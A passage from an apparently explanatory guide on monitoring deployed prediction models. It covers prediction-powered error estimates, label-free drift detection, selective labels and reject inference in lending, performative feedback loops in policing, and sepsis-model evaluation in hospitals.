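Some organisations can quickly get the right answer for a few cases by paying someone to check them. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide 5,000 claims a month, and caseworkers recheck 200 of them at random. They find 14 wrong decisions, an error rate of 7.0%. With only 200 claims, this estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

The office can improve the estimate with a second model that predicts which decisions are wrong. This model flags 4.0% of the 4,800 unchecked claims and 4.5% of the 200 rechecked ones. It evidently misses some errors, but the rechecked claims show by how much. The prediction-powered estimate adds this gap to the predicted error rate for the unchecked claims:

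0.040 + (0.070 − 0.045) = 0.065

The estimated error rate is therefore 6.5%. The method is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the correction removes the second model's bias. A good second model also makes the estimate more precise. If eight of the nine rechecked claims it flagged were wrong, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, roughly what the office would get from rechecking 360 claims without a second model.

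Zhang, Cai and colleagues combined this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). They added a weight, adjusted using past data, that controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. In their main experiments, each time step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. They compared their method with the original test, which uses only the labelled cases, and with a method that uses only unlabelled cases during monitoring.

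In one experiment, researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the photographs. In another, they monitored a small language model answering questions from several standard question sets, and made the questions harder from step 200. A larger language model supplied the predicted labels.

| | Error passes tolerance | Alarm, prediction-powered | Alarm, labelled cases only |
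|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy photographs | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The method without new labels raised no alarm in the photograph experiment. The prediction-powered method was faster than the original test, but only by 30 to 40 steps on delays of 200 or more. Better predicted labels led to earlier alarms. In the question experiment, with the weight adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest.

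In a separate run of the question experiment with no harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout. Most of the experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. Many organisations would find this too high, but a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

The method requires true labels for some cases at every step, and those cases must represent the unlabelled ones. A benefits office can meet this condition by rechecking random claims. The lender can't meet it for twelve-month defaults, because in February it can't know whether a January borrower will default in November. It could apply the method to an earlier outcome, such as default within four months, but that outcome would have the weaknesses of other early signs.

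### Monitoring without any labels

A simple way to estimate performance without labels is to calculate it from the model's own probabilities. This works only while the model is well calibrated. When rents rise, the estimate stays at 300 defaults, so it is wrong just when the lender needs it. Solozobov raises this objection to confidence-based performance estimation, a more sophisticated version of this method that is available in open-source monitoring software.

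*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that looks for disagreement between models. Several models may fit the training data equally well but give different answers for unfamiliar cases. If they start to disagree more, the deployed model may be making more mistakes.

D3M trains a model with a range of plausible last layers instead of one. For a batch of cases, it draws 5,000 sets of answers from this range and finds the set that differs most from the main model's answers. It does this on 1,000 batches of familiar data to measure how much disagreement is normal. After deployment, it raises an alarm if the largest disagreement in a new batch is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the normal values.

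Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods on three public datasets in which the model was known to perform worse on the new data. The datasets covered heart patients from different hospitals, small photographs, and tissue slides that hospitals had stained and scanned differently. The table shows how often D3M detected the change for batches of different sizes.

| | 10 cases | 50 cases | 200 cases | Best other method, 50 cases |
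|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | 38% | 69% | 99% | 98% (domain classifier) |
| Photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% (Detectron) |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% (Detectron) |

Detectron also relies on disagreement, but it has to train more models after deployment and needs the original training data for this. D3M needs neither, which is useful for a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device. But D3M's results were less stable. On the heart data, its detection rate fell from 38% with 10 cases to 25% with 20, and it varied widely between runs.

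They also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicted death within 14 days. The model's accuracy hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then applied it to groups that included more and more people over 85, its accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

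The detection rates for the three public datasets are probably too optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same shifts they tested it on, which an organisation could not do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs, so the low false-alarm rate on these datasets was a condition for inclusion, not a result. As they suggest, an organisation could still use labelled or unlabelled data from before launch to reject a badly calibrated monitor.

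More fundamentally, the proof assumes that the correct answer for a given case stays the same, so it doesn't cover concept drift.

### Drift that no label-free method can detect

Input checks can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that no other label-free method can either. Tracking a model's confidence or its disagreement with other models doesn't help, because both are computed from the same inputs.

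Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, give the example of a model that used survey answers from technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. The model relied heavily on whether people said their condition interfered with their work. The researchers built a simulation of the survey and gradually halved the strength of the link between this answer and seeking treatment, as might happen if people lost faith in professional help. The distribution of the inputs stayed the same.

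When the model predicted that someone had sought treatment, it was right 78% of the time at the start and 69% at the end. None of three kinds of input check gave a reliable alarm. One produced scattered alerts, but they didn't become more frequent as the drift grew. The overall share of people seeking treatment barely changed, so an organisation that tracked outcomes without matching them to predictions could also have missed the problem.

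Solozobov ran a similar test on 590,540 real online payments. He left the inputs unchanged but relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate in the last month was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. Every label-free signal stayed exactly the same. This was inevitable because those signals don't use the labels, but it illustrates how normal a monitoring report can look after such a change. When he instead added noise to three of the inputs, the monitor detected the change in every month.

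*Time to Retrain?* (2024) notes that methods for detecting concept drift without labels rely on the assumption that inputs and risks often change together. When only the risks change, the lender needs at least the first few months of repayments to detect the change.

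## How can a lender learn about the applicants it refused?

Even after a full year, the lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. It refuses 4,000 of its 10,000 monthly applicants, who never get the chance to repay. Its outcome data are therefore selective labels, meaning that the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would miss her hearing only if the judge releases her.

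In these data, a wrongful refusal looks the same as a correct one. If the lender's cut-off is a 12% risk of default, a refusal is wrongful only if the applicant's true risk was below 12%. An applicant with a true risk of 20% would probably have repaid, but refusing her was still correct under the lender's rule. A single loan wouldn't reveal her true risk, because she would either repay or default, so the lender can only measure risk across groups of refused applicants.

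### Why the accuracy figures look too good

Suppose the model predicts an average default risk of 5% for approved applicants and 20% for refused ones, or 300 and 800 expected defaults. If 300 approved borrowers default, the lender's calibration report shows no error. But if only 400 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the model has predicted twice their actual risk, and the lender can't detect this because it has no repayment records for them. Tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

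The hidden error can also be in the opposite direction, making a model look safer than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly approved applicants and retrained its model on the results. A test on past approvals predicted that 1.4% of the loans the model chose would go bad, but the figure was 21% on a representative sample of new applicants. The test was too easy because earlier versions of the model had already removed most of the bad risks from the test data.

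Retraining on approved applicants can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, all of whom have the good outcome. The records therefore contain no outcomes for other applicants that could correct the model. The more strongly the model favours the accepted kind, the better it fits the records, so retraining pushes it to its most extreme setting.

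### Filling in the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and using the estimates to train or test a model. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, some researchers attribute any benefit from it to chance, while others see moderate gains.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test it properly because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. They trained models with nine correction methods and compared them with a model that ignored refused applicants. For seven of the nine methods, the table shows the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

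| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Ignores them | 23.9% |
| All bad | Labels every one as a bad risk | 31.4% |
| Bureau scores | Labels them by their credit-bureau score | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | Labels them by the existing model's score | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Assigns outcomes at an assumed rate within each score band | 24.0% |
| Heckman model | Models approval and repayment together | 23.8% |
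| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels a selected few, leaving out those least like approved applicants | 22.1% |

Labelling every refused applicant as bad did worst, because it builds all past refusals into the new model, including the mistaken ones. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, reduced the share of loans that went bad by less than two percentage points.

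Many of these methods assume that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details carry the same risk. This is reasonable if the model alone makes the decisions, but then the lender may have no approved applicants with similar details to learn from. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) found that 66% of the applications LendingClub declined in 2014 had a credit score below 662, the lowest score it funded. If staff make exceptions, the lender can see whether some of these applicants repay, but staff may have approved them for reasons missing from the file, such as a convincing explanation of an old debt.

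Some methods allow for unrecorded reasons for refusal, but they need a characteristic that predicts repayment and played no part in the approval decision. Bücker found none he could use among the 13 characteristics recorded by a German bank, which had approved 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. An earlier analysis he co-wrote had relied on months at the current address, which hardly affected approval but also hardly predicted default. The analysis estimated that a good borrower's odds of approval were 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded details, with an approximate 95% range from 1.6 to 630,000.

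Bücker argues that we should expect this difficulty, because a lender that approves people by predicted default will use any characteristic that helps its model predict default. To be a usable exception, a characteristic would have to predict default in a way the model cannot represent. For example, both very low and very high values might mean more risk when the model can fit only a straight line.

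Using a model trained on approved applicants to check refusals can also be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, applied such a model to refused applicants. None scored as low-risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals were "grounded in genuine credit risk indicators". But a model that overstates the risk of people unlike past borrowers would give the same result.

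A more sophisticated method has the same limitation. Kozodoi and colleagues drew random outcomes for refused applicants using an existing model's probabilities, calculated the new model's accuracy, and averaged the results over many draws. This reduced the typical error in estimating how well the model ranked applicants from 12 percentage points to 1. The method is useful for testing a model when the existing model's probabilities are roughly right. But the lender can't use it to check whether a 20% default estimate is too high for its refused applicants, because about 20% of the invented outcomes will be defaults.

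A lender can instead calculate a range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases with the same details. At a risk of 20%, the odds of default are 0.25. If the true odds for refused applicants could be anywhere between half and twice that, their risk would lie between 11% and 33%, or between 444 and 1,333 defaults among 4,000 people. More records from the same approval process would not narrow this range, and the factor of two has to come from outside the data. The method also requires some approvals among every kind of applicant, so it does not help with applicants below a strict minimum score.

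### Loans from other lenders

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau may be able to supply their repayment records. These records provide real outcomes, although *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that buying them can be unrealistic for some lenders.

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 refused applicants get a similar loan from another lender and 80 of them default. Their default rate is 8%, but the other lender chose them, perhaps using information the first lender didn't have, so the rate may not apply to the 3,000 whose outcomes are unknown. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all 4,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 77%. The loan terms may also differ, and someone who defaults at a very high interest rate might have repaid a loan at a lower one.

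If each record costs money, the lender can start with the records most likely to change its conclusions. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayments and then recovering about 16% of them. Choosing cases by how much uncertainty they could remove about the model's largest errors eliminated a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% when choosing at random.

### Strict and lenient staff

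A lender can also learn about refused applicants by comparing loan officers who differ in leniency. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two loan officers. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 64 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 36 default. The 200 extra approvals brought 28 extra defaults, so applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve have a default rate of about 14%.

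Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. In this example, the lender would take the lenient officer's 800 borrowers and remove the 200 that the model rates riskiest. If 24 of the remaining 600 defaulted, the model would have done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

The comparison fails if the lenient officer receives easier cases. The 14% estimate also assumes that she would approve everyone the strict officer would. Neither calculation covers the 200 applicants whom even she refuses. A lender that applies one automatic cut-off to everyone can't use this method, because it relies on some officers being more lenient than others.

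### Applicants near the cut-off

An automated lender can learn about some of the applicants it refused by checking how many of the borrowers it only just approved default. Suppose it refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12%. If 500 borrowers had predicted risks between 10% and 12%, about 55 should default. If only 30 do, applicants just above 12% are probably safer than the model predicts too, because they differ little from the borrowers just below the cutoff.

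This assumes that risk changes smoothly around the cut-off. It would be misleading if, for example, applicants had learned which answers would get them just under 12%. It also provides little evidence about applicants far above the cut-off, such as someone with a predicted risk of 35%.

If the lender can obtain later information about people on both sides of the cut-off, such as whether they fell behind on rent, a sudden difference at the cut-off suggests that the loan itself helped or harmed the borrowers, but it doesn't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

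### Approving some applicants at random

The most direct solution is to approve a small random share of the people the lender would otherwise refuse. If it chooses 2% of the 4,000 and all of them accept, it makes 80 extra loans a month. The model predicts that 16 of these borrowers (20%) will default. Suppose that a year later, 8 (10%) have defaulted.

The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 80), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 17%. An exact method, which suits small samples better, gives 4% to 19%. If the true rate were 20%, 8 or fewer defaults would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

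The lender can reasonably conclude that the model overestimated the average risk of that month's refused applicants, but not that the true average is 10% or that half of its refusals were wrong. The interval includes 12%, so the average risk could be on either side of the cut-off. An average of 10% could also combine many people with a risk of 3% and others with a risk of 40%, and the result doesn't show which applicants are in which group.

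Repeating the experiment for a year would produce 960 loans. At the same default rate, the interval would narrow to about 8% to 12%, but the last outcomes would arrive two years after the start. The sample would still include too few people from small groups. In the earlier example, where a coding change led the lender to refuse 60 creditworthy people each month, a 2% sample would include about one of them a month.

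Monedo's random approvals gave a much less favourable result than this invented example. Of the 1,967 borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved normally. The random sample came from all applicants, so it included some whom Monedo would have approved anyway. Kozodoi and colleagues put its usual approval rate at 20% to 40%. If the 39% figure also applied to the people in the sample whom Monedo would normally approve, between 73% and 84% of the rest fell that far behind. Monedo was therefore right that these applicants were riskier on average, but roughly a fifth of them would have kept up their payments.

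In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) used three existing datasets to study random approval as a check on repeated retraining. With reject inference, the models' accuracy rose while their ability to screen out defaulters collapsed. This can happen because defaults are rare. A model that predicts repayment for all 6,000 of the invented lender's borrowers would be 95% accurate but identify no defaulters. Approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to reveal how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

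### Who bears the cost?

The financial cost depends on how many of the loans default. If the invented lender earns $150 when a borrower repays and loses $1,100 when one defaults, it breaks even at a default risk of 12%. It would expect to lose $8,000 a month on the 80 loans, but if only 8 defaulted, it would make $2,000.

Defaulting also harms the borrowers. The invented lender would lend to 80 people a month while expecting 16 of them to default, and the borrowers may take approval as a sign that they can afford the debt. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, and probably around 1,000 of them would not normally have received a loan.

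A lender can reduce this harm by leaving out people who clearly can't afford the payments, offering smaller loans or waiving late fees. But it will learn nothing about the people it leaves out, and someone who repays a smaller loan might not have repaid the one the lender refused. The lender can also give applicants just below the approval standard a higher chance of selection than the riskiest ones. It can correct for the unequal chances when it calculates the average, as long as nobody's chance is zero.

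Doing nothing can also harm people. The invented lender refuses 48,000 applications a year using risk estimates it has never checked. If those estimates are too high, the lender will keep turning away creditworthy people, and it won't be able to see the mistake in its own results.

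## What if the model's decisions change the outcomes it is judged by?

A lender's decisions can also change what happens to the borrowers it can observe. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 existing borrowers a 30% risk of default, and the lender offers them all payment relief, such as lower instalments for a few months. Over the next year, 150 default instead of the expected 300.

The relief may have halved the defaults, or the true risk may have been 15% all along and the relief did nothing. The repayment records would be the same in both cases, and a calibration check would indicate that the model predicted twice the actual risk.

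Suppose the relief did work, so the alarm was false. If the lender responds by retraining the model on these records, the new model will predict a 15% default risk for such borrowers. If the lender offers relief only above a predicted risk of 20%, it will stop offering it to them, and 300 of the next 1,000 will default instead of 150.

A model's predictions can affect the data or outcomes it is later judged by. This effect, called performativity, can also hide harm. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. If 10% of 1,000 borrowers would default on normal terms, but the model predicts 16% and the higher interest rate raises defaults to 16%, the model will look perfectly calibrated even though the higher rate caused 60 extra defaults. *Revisiting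 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from what happens, and raises the question of whether such a model is valuable at all.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that results when an organisation acts on that model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it produces itself:

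PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its inputs and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, or size of the error. Changing the model also changes the data, which ordinary training treats as fixed. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces gives the same model.

The relief policy above has no stable point, because a prediction above 20% leads to 15% defaults and a prediction below 20% leads to 30%. Suppose instead that the lender offers more relief to riskier borrowers, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the default rate half a point below 30%. A prediction of 30% still leads to 15% defaults, but retraining has a different result.

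| Model | Relief above 20%: predicted | Defaults | Graded relief: predicted | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Third | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 18.8% |
| Fourth | 15% | 30% | 18.8% | 20.6% |
| Fifth | 30% | 15% | 20.6% | 19.7% |

Under graded relief, the predictions settle at 20%. With outcomes that take a year, these five models would take at least five years.

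Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people's outcomes don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. The exact condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For a single predicted rate and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the default rate must move by less than one point for each point of prediction. Graded relief meets this condition because it moves the default rate by half a point. A sharp cut-off breaks it because a tiny change in the prediction can switch relief on or off for everyone.

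A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. In the graded example, predicting 27.5% would bring more relief and cut defaults to about 16%. The predictions would be badly calibrated, but the average squared error would fall from 0.160 to 0.149, because outcomes are easier to predict when most people repay. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the model has only a weak effect on the data.

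Neither property measures whether borrowers are better off. A lender could get a very low performative risk by setting terms so harsh that nearly everyone defaults, and predicting those defaults. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that this framework leaves out the case in which nobody uses the model, so the framework can't express whether using the model helped. To decide on relief, the lender needs to predict the risk of default without it, but the records of people who received relief don't show whether they would have defaulted otherwise.

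### Records that follow the decisions

In the relief example, the lender's decisions changed how many people defaulted. Decisions can also distort the records through a data feedback loop, even if nothing changes in the world. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime. Officers then record more crime there, partly because they are there to see it.

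"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" models predictive policing as an urn of balls, red for recorded incidents in area A and black for those in area B. Each day, someone draws a ball to decide where to send the only officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds an incident, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, the urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 black, and the officer finds an incident on every visit. If the first two draws are red, the share of red rises from 60% to 64% and then 67%. A black ball on the third draw brings it back to 62%. The correct share is 50%, but the process has no tendency to move towards it. The share eventually settles at a random value, and the starting balls affect which values are likely. With this start, area A ends up with more than half of the visits about 75% of the time.

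When crime rates differ, the officer eventually makes nearly all visits to the area with the higher rate. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the visits. But when B already has 60% of the recorded incidents, it gains 62% of the new ones, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues show that this share approaches 100%, but with rates this close the drift is very slow. By the time A has 10,000 recorded incidents, B will typically have only a few times as many.

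One correction is to discard more of the records from the areas that police visit most. If predictive policing software sends an officer to area A on 90% of days and to area B on the other 10%, it keeps only 10% of the incidents found in A and 90% of those found in B. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, the officer would find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B, and the software would keep about 9 from each.

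Ensign and colleagues tested this in simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents and calculated from estimated drug use that 56.7% of police should go to the first. The uncorrected urn sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. In year-long simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, allocations varied widely between runs. Filtering PredPol's input data in the same way brought the average allocation close to the correct share, but individual allocations were still noisy.

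The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, discarding records based on the number of visits won't remove that bias. A benefits office that sends investigators wherever they found fraud before could have the same problem. It could adjust for how often it investigates each kind of claim, but only if it investigates every kind at least occasionally.

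### How loans change borrowers

A loan can change the borrower's credit score, which lenders will use in later decisions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this with a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. For a borrower with a 5% risk of default, the expected change is:

0.95 × 75 − 0.05 × 150 = about +64 points

At a 40% risk of default, a borrower's expected score change is −15 points. Borrowers break even at a risk of one in three, well above the hypothetical lender's cut-off of 12%. Liu and colleagues show that a lender seeking only profit will not lower a group's average score as long as the lender's break-even risk is below the borrowers'.

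"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) applied its model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and compared a profit-seeking lender with one that had to approve the same share of Black and white applicants. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, because the lender approved too many people who were likely to default. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was more cautious and the average did not fall.

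The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal doesn't change the applicant's score, but refusals can still widen a gap between groups. In the earlier example, the lender wrongly refused 60 creditworthy members of a small group each month. If each had a 5% risk of default, each would miss an expected gain of 64 points while similar people elsewhere received it. Lower scores for the group in a later model could then be accurate, even though the earlier refusals helped cause the difference. To detect this, the lender would have to track the scores of both approved and refused applicants, as well as defaults.

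### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

In hospitals, treatment can also affect a model's inputs as well as its outcomes. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, needs fast treatment, so many hospitals use models to warn of it. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treatment, the patient's record changes. A model that then raises the patient's risk score may be accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

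The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, sold by Epic Systems, whose records software was used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university published a study of 38,455 hospital stays in 2021. They left out scores that the model produced after a clinician had already intervened. The remaining scores ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, below the 76% to 83% Epic had stated, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

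Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% across outside evaluations, with the lowest slightly below chance. Some of the variation comes from the patients: the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Results can also depend on which predictions a study counts. Many studies count one score per patient, such as the highest of the stay, which may come after treatment has begun.

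Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found that it ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time. But staff received many alerts, many of them false, and results varied between hospitals. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. These figures are higher than the 63% reported in 2021, but they are comparable only if both studies stopped counting predictions at the same point in a patient's care.

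### Monitoring the untreated

A successful warning can also look like a mistake. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops septic shock, the records show a high predicted risk and no shock. Monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment avoids this problem but can mislead in another way. Doctors mostly treat patients with high predicted risk, so the untreated are an unusually low-risk group, and the model's overall error rate among them may change just because doctors start treating more people.

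Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can still monitor calibration at each level of predicted risk if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded details, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would fall ill without treatment, but only 25% of the untreated do, because doctors recognise and treat some of the sicker ones. If the rate among the untreated later rises to 35% and the gap is still 5 points, then 40% of all patients with that score would now fall ill without treatment.

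They monitored simulated patients with a version of the CUSUM chart from the earlier section on late outcomes. When risks had changed most among high-risk patients, detection took much longer if doctors followed the model closely, because few of those patients remained untreated. When the change was symmetric across low and high risks, how closely doctors followed the model made little difference. If doctors began relying more on unrecorded information at the same time as the risks changed, the chart's ability to detect the change fell by 30%.

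Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large shift, the median alarm came 80 patients later than with a fixed model. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. A missing alarm can therefore mean that retraining has worked, but only if the retraining data isn't distorted as the relief records were.

Feng and colleagues also tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had altered who had surgery, and the virus may have harmed some patients' health. The chart couldn't separate these causes. Doctors had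 not been using the model, so the example tests the chart on real data but doesn't test the effect of doctors acting on the model's predictions.

### Choosing what to measure

The same problem affects simpler measures. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 50 of them would return if they had no follow-up appointment. If the appointments prevent 20 of these returns, only 30 patients come back, and the model appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 50%.

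In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue that a hospital should first define in causal terms what it wants to know, such as how many patients would return if none had a follow-up. They compared three things a monitor could check: the model's average accuracy when it predicts a return or no return, the same accuracy within chosen subgroups, and whether its risk estimates are too extreme for any subgroup. For each, they simulated data in which doctors chose the treatment and data in which chance partly decided it.

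The first two checks correct for treatment choices by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. A patient who had a 20% chance of receiving no follow-up, and received none, counts five times. This weighting becomes unreliable when doctors follow the model so closely that some patients have almost no chance of receiving a particular treatment. The third check avoids these weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk predicted for the treatment she received.

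A simple monitor that ignored treatment choices was the fastest to detect a change when risks changed for everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fastest in the first case partly because its accuracy figure had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, the third check was consistently the best at detecting a change. Random treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common without it, and slowed detection when the change affected patients without appointments.

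Feng and colleagues consider the third check on ordinary, non-randomised data a reasonable choice for this case. But it assumes that the records include everything relevant to the doctor's decision, and an alarm may mean only that the model was never well calibrated for some subgroup.

### A test with random predictions

An organisation can also test for performativity before it deploys a model. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a method called OP-AB. It assigns one of two predictions to each case at random, lets people act on it, and compares the outcomes with a chi-squared test. Because the predictions are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike in other ways, so a significant difference suggests that the prediction itself affects the outcome.

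If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, they estimate that each group needs this many cases at the 5% significance level:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

If 30% of borrowers default without relief and 15% default with it, N is about 60. But the formula puts the expected result exactly at the threshold for significance, so a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. The lender would need about 120 borrowers per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. If relief cut defaults only from 30% to 27%, the formula would give an N of about 1,740, and an 80% chance of detection would require even more borrowers.

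Their simulations confirmed that large effects are easy to detect, while small ones can go undetected even with 10,000 cases per group. They also used data from a Japanese online fashion shop that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of a page. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect for men was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. In the women's data, the test reported an effect in at most about 4% of samples. Because an item's position is not really a prediction about a customer, this evaluated the statistical method more than it evaluated a decision model.

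Gower-Winter and Krempl assume that predictions affect everyone in a similar way. If relief helps some borrowers and leads others into longer debt, the two effects can cancel out, so finding no difference doesn't rule out performativity. They also leave out delays, but a lender would have to wait a year for the result. Random predictions may be harmless in a shop, but a lender that acted on them would give some people the wrong treatment on purpose.

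### Withholding help from a random group

A more limited experiment keeps the model in use but withholds the intervention from a random few. Suppose the lender withholds relief from 100 of the 1,000 borrowers and offers it to the rest. If the model was right and relief works, about 135 of the 900 and 30 of the 100 will default. The estimated benefit is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24. If relief does nothing and the true risk is 15%, only about 15 of the 100 will default. The lender can therefore tell the two explanations apart, and it can train the next model on outcomes without relief. When it combines these 100 with borrowers who would never have been offered relief, it should count each of the 100 ten times, so that they represent all 1,000.

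If relief works, the experiment also causes about 15 defaults that the lender could have prevented. A smaller group would reduce this harm but might leave the answer unclear.

The lender could instead withhold only the model's score and let staff decide without it. Feng and colleagues mention a similar option for hospitals, where some patients would receive care without the model's recommendations if this is ethical. Suppose staff without the score would give relief to 40% of these borrowers, regardless of their true risk. Then 24% would default, compared with 15% when the score leads to relief for everyone. The 9-point difference measures the benefit of using the model, which the first experiment does not measure. But the 24% includes borrowers both with and without relief, so it does not directly test the model's 30% estimate.

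Withholding an intervention is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it helps, or when there isn't enough for everyone. If the lender can afford relief for only 500 of the 1,000, a lottery creates a comparison group without reducing the number of people who get relief, although it may pass over those in greatest need. A lender introducing relief gradually could randomize the order in which its branches start offering it.

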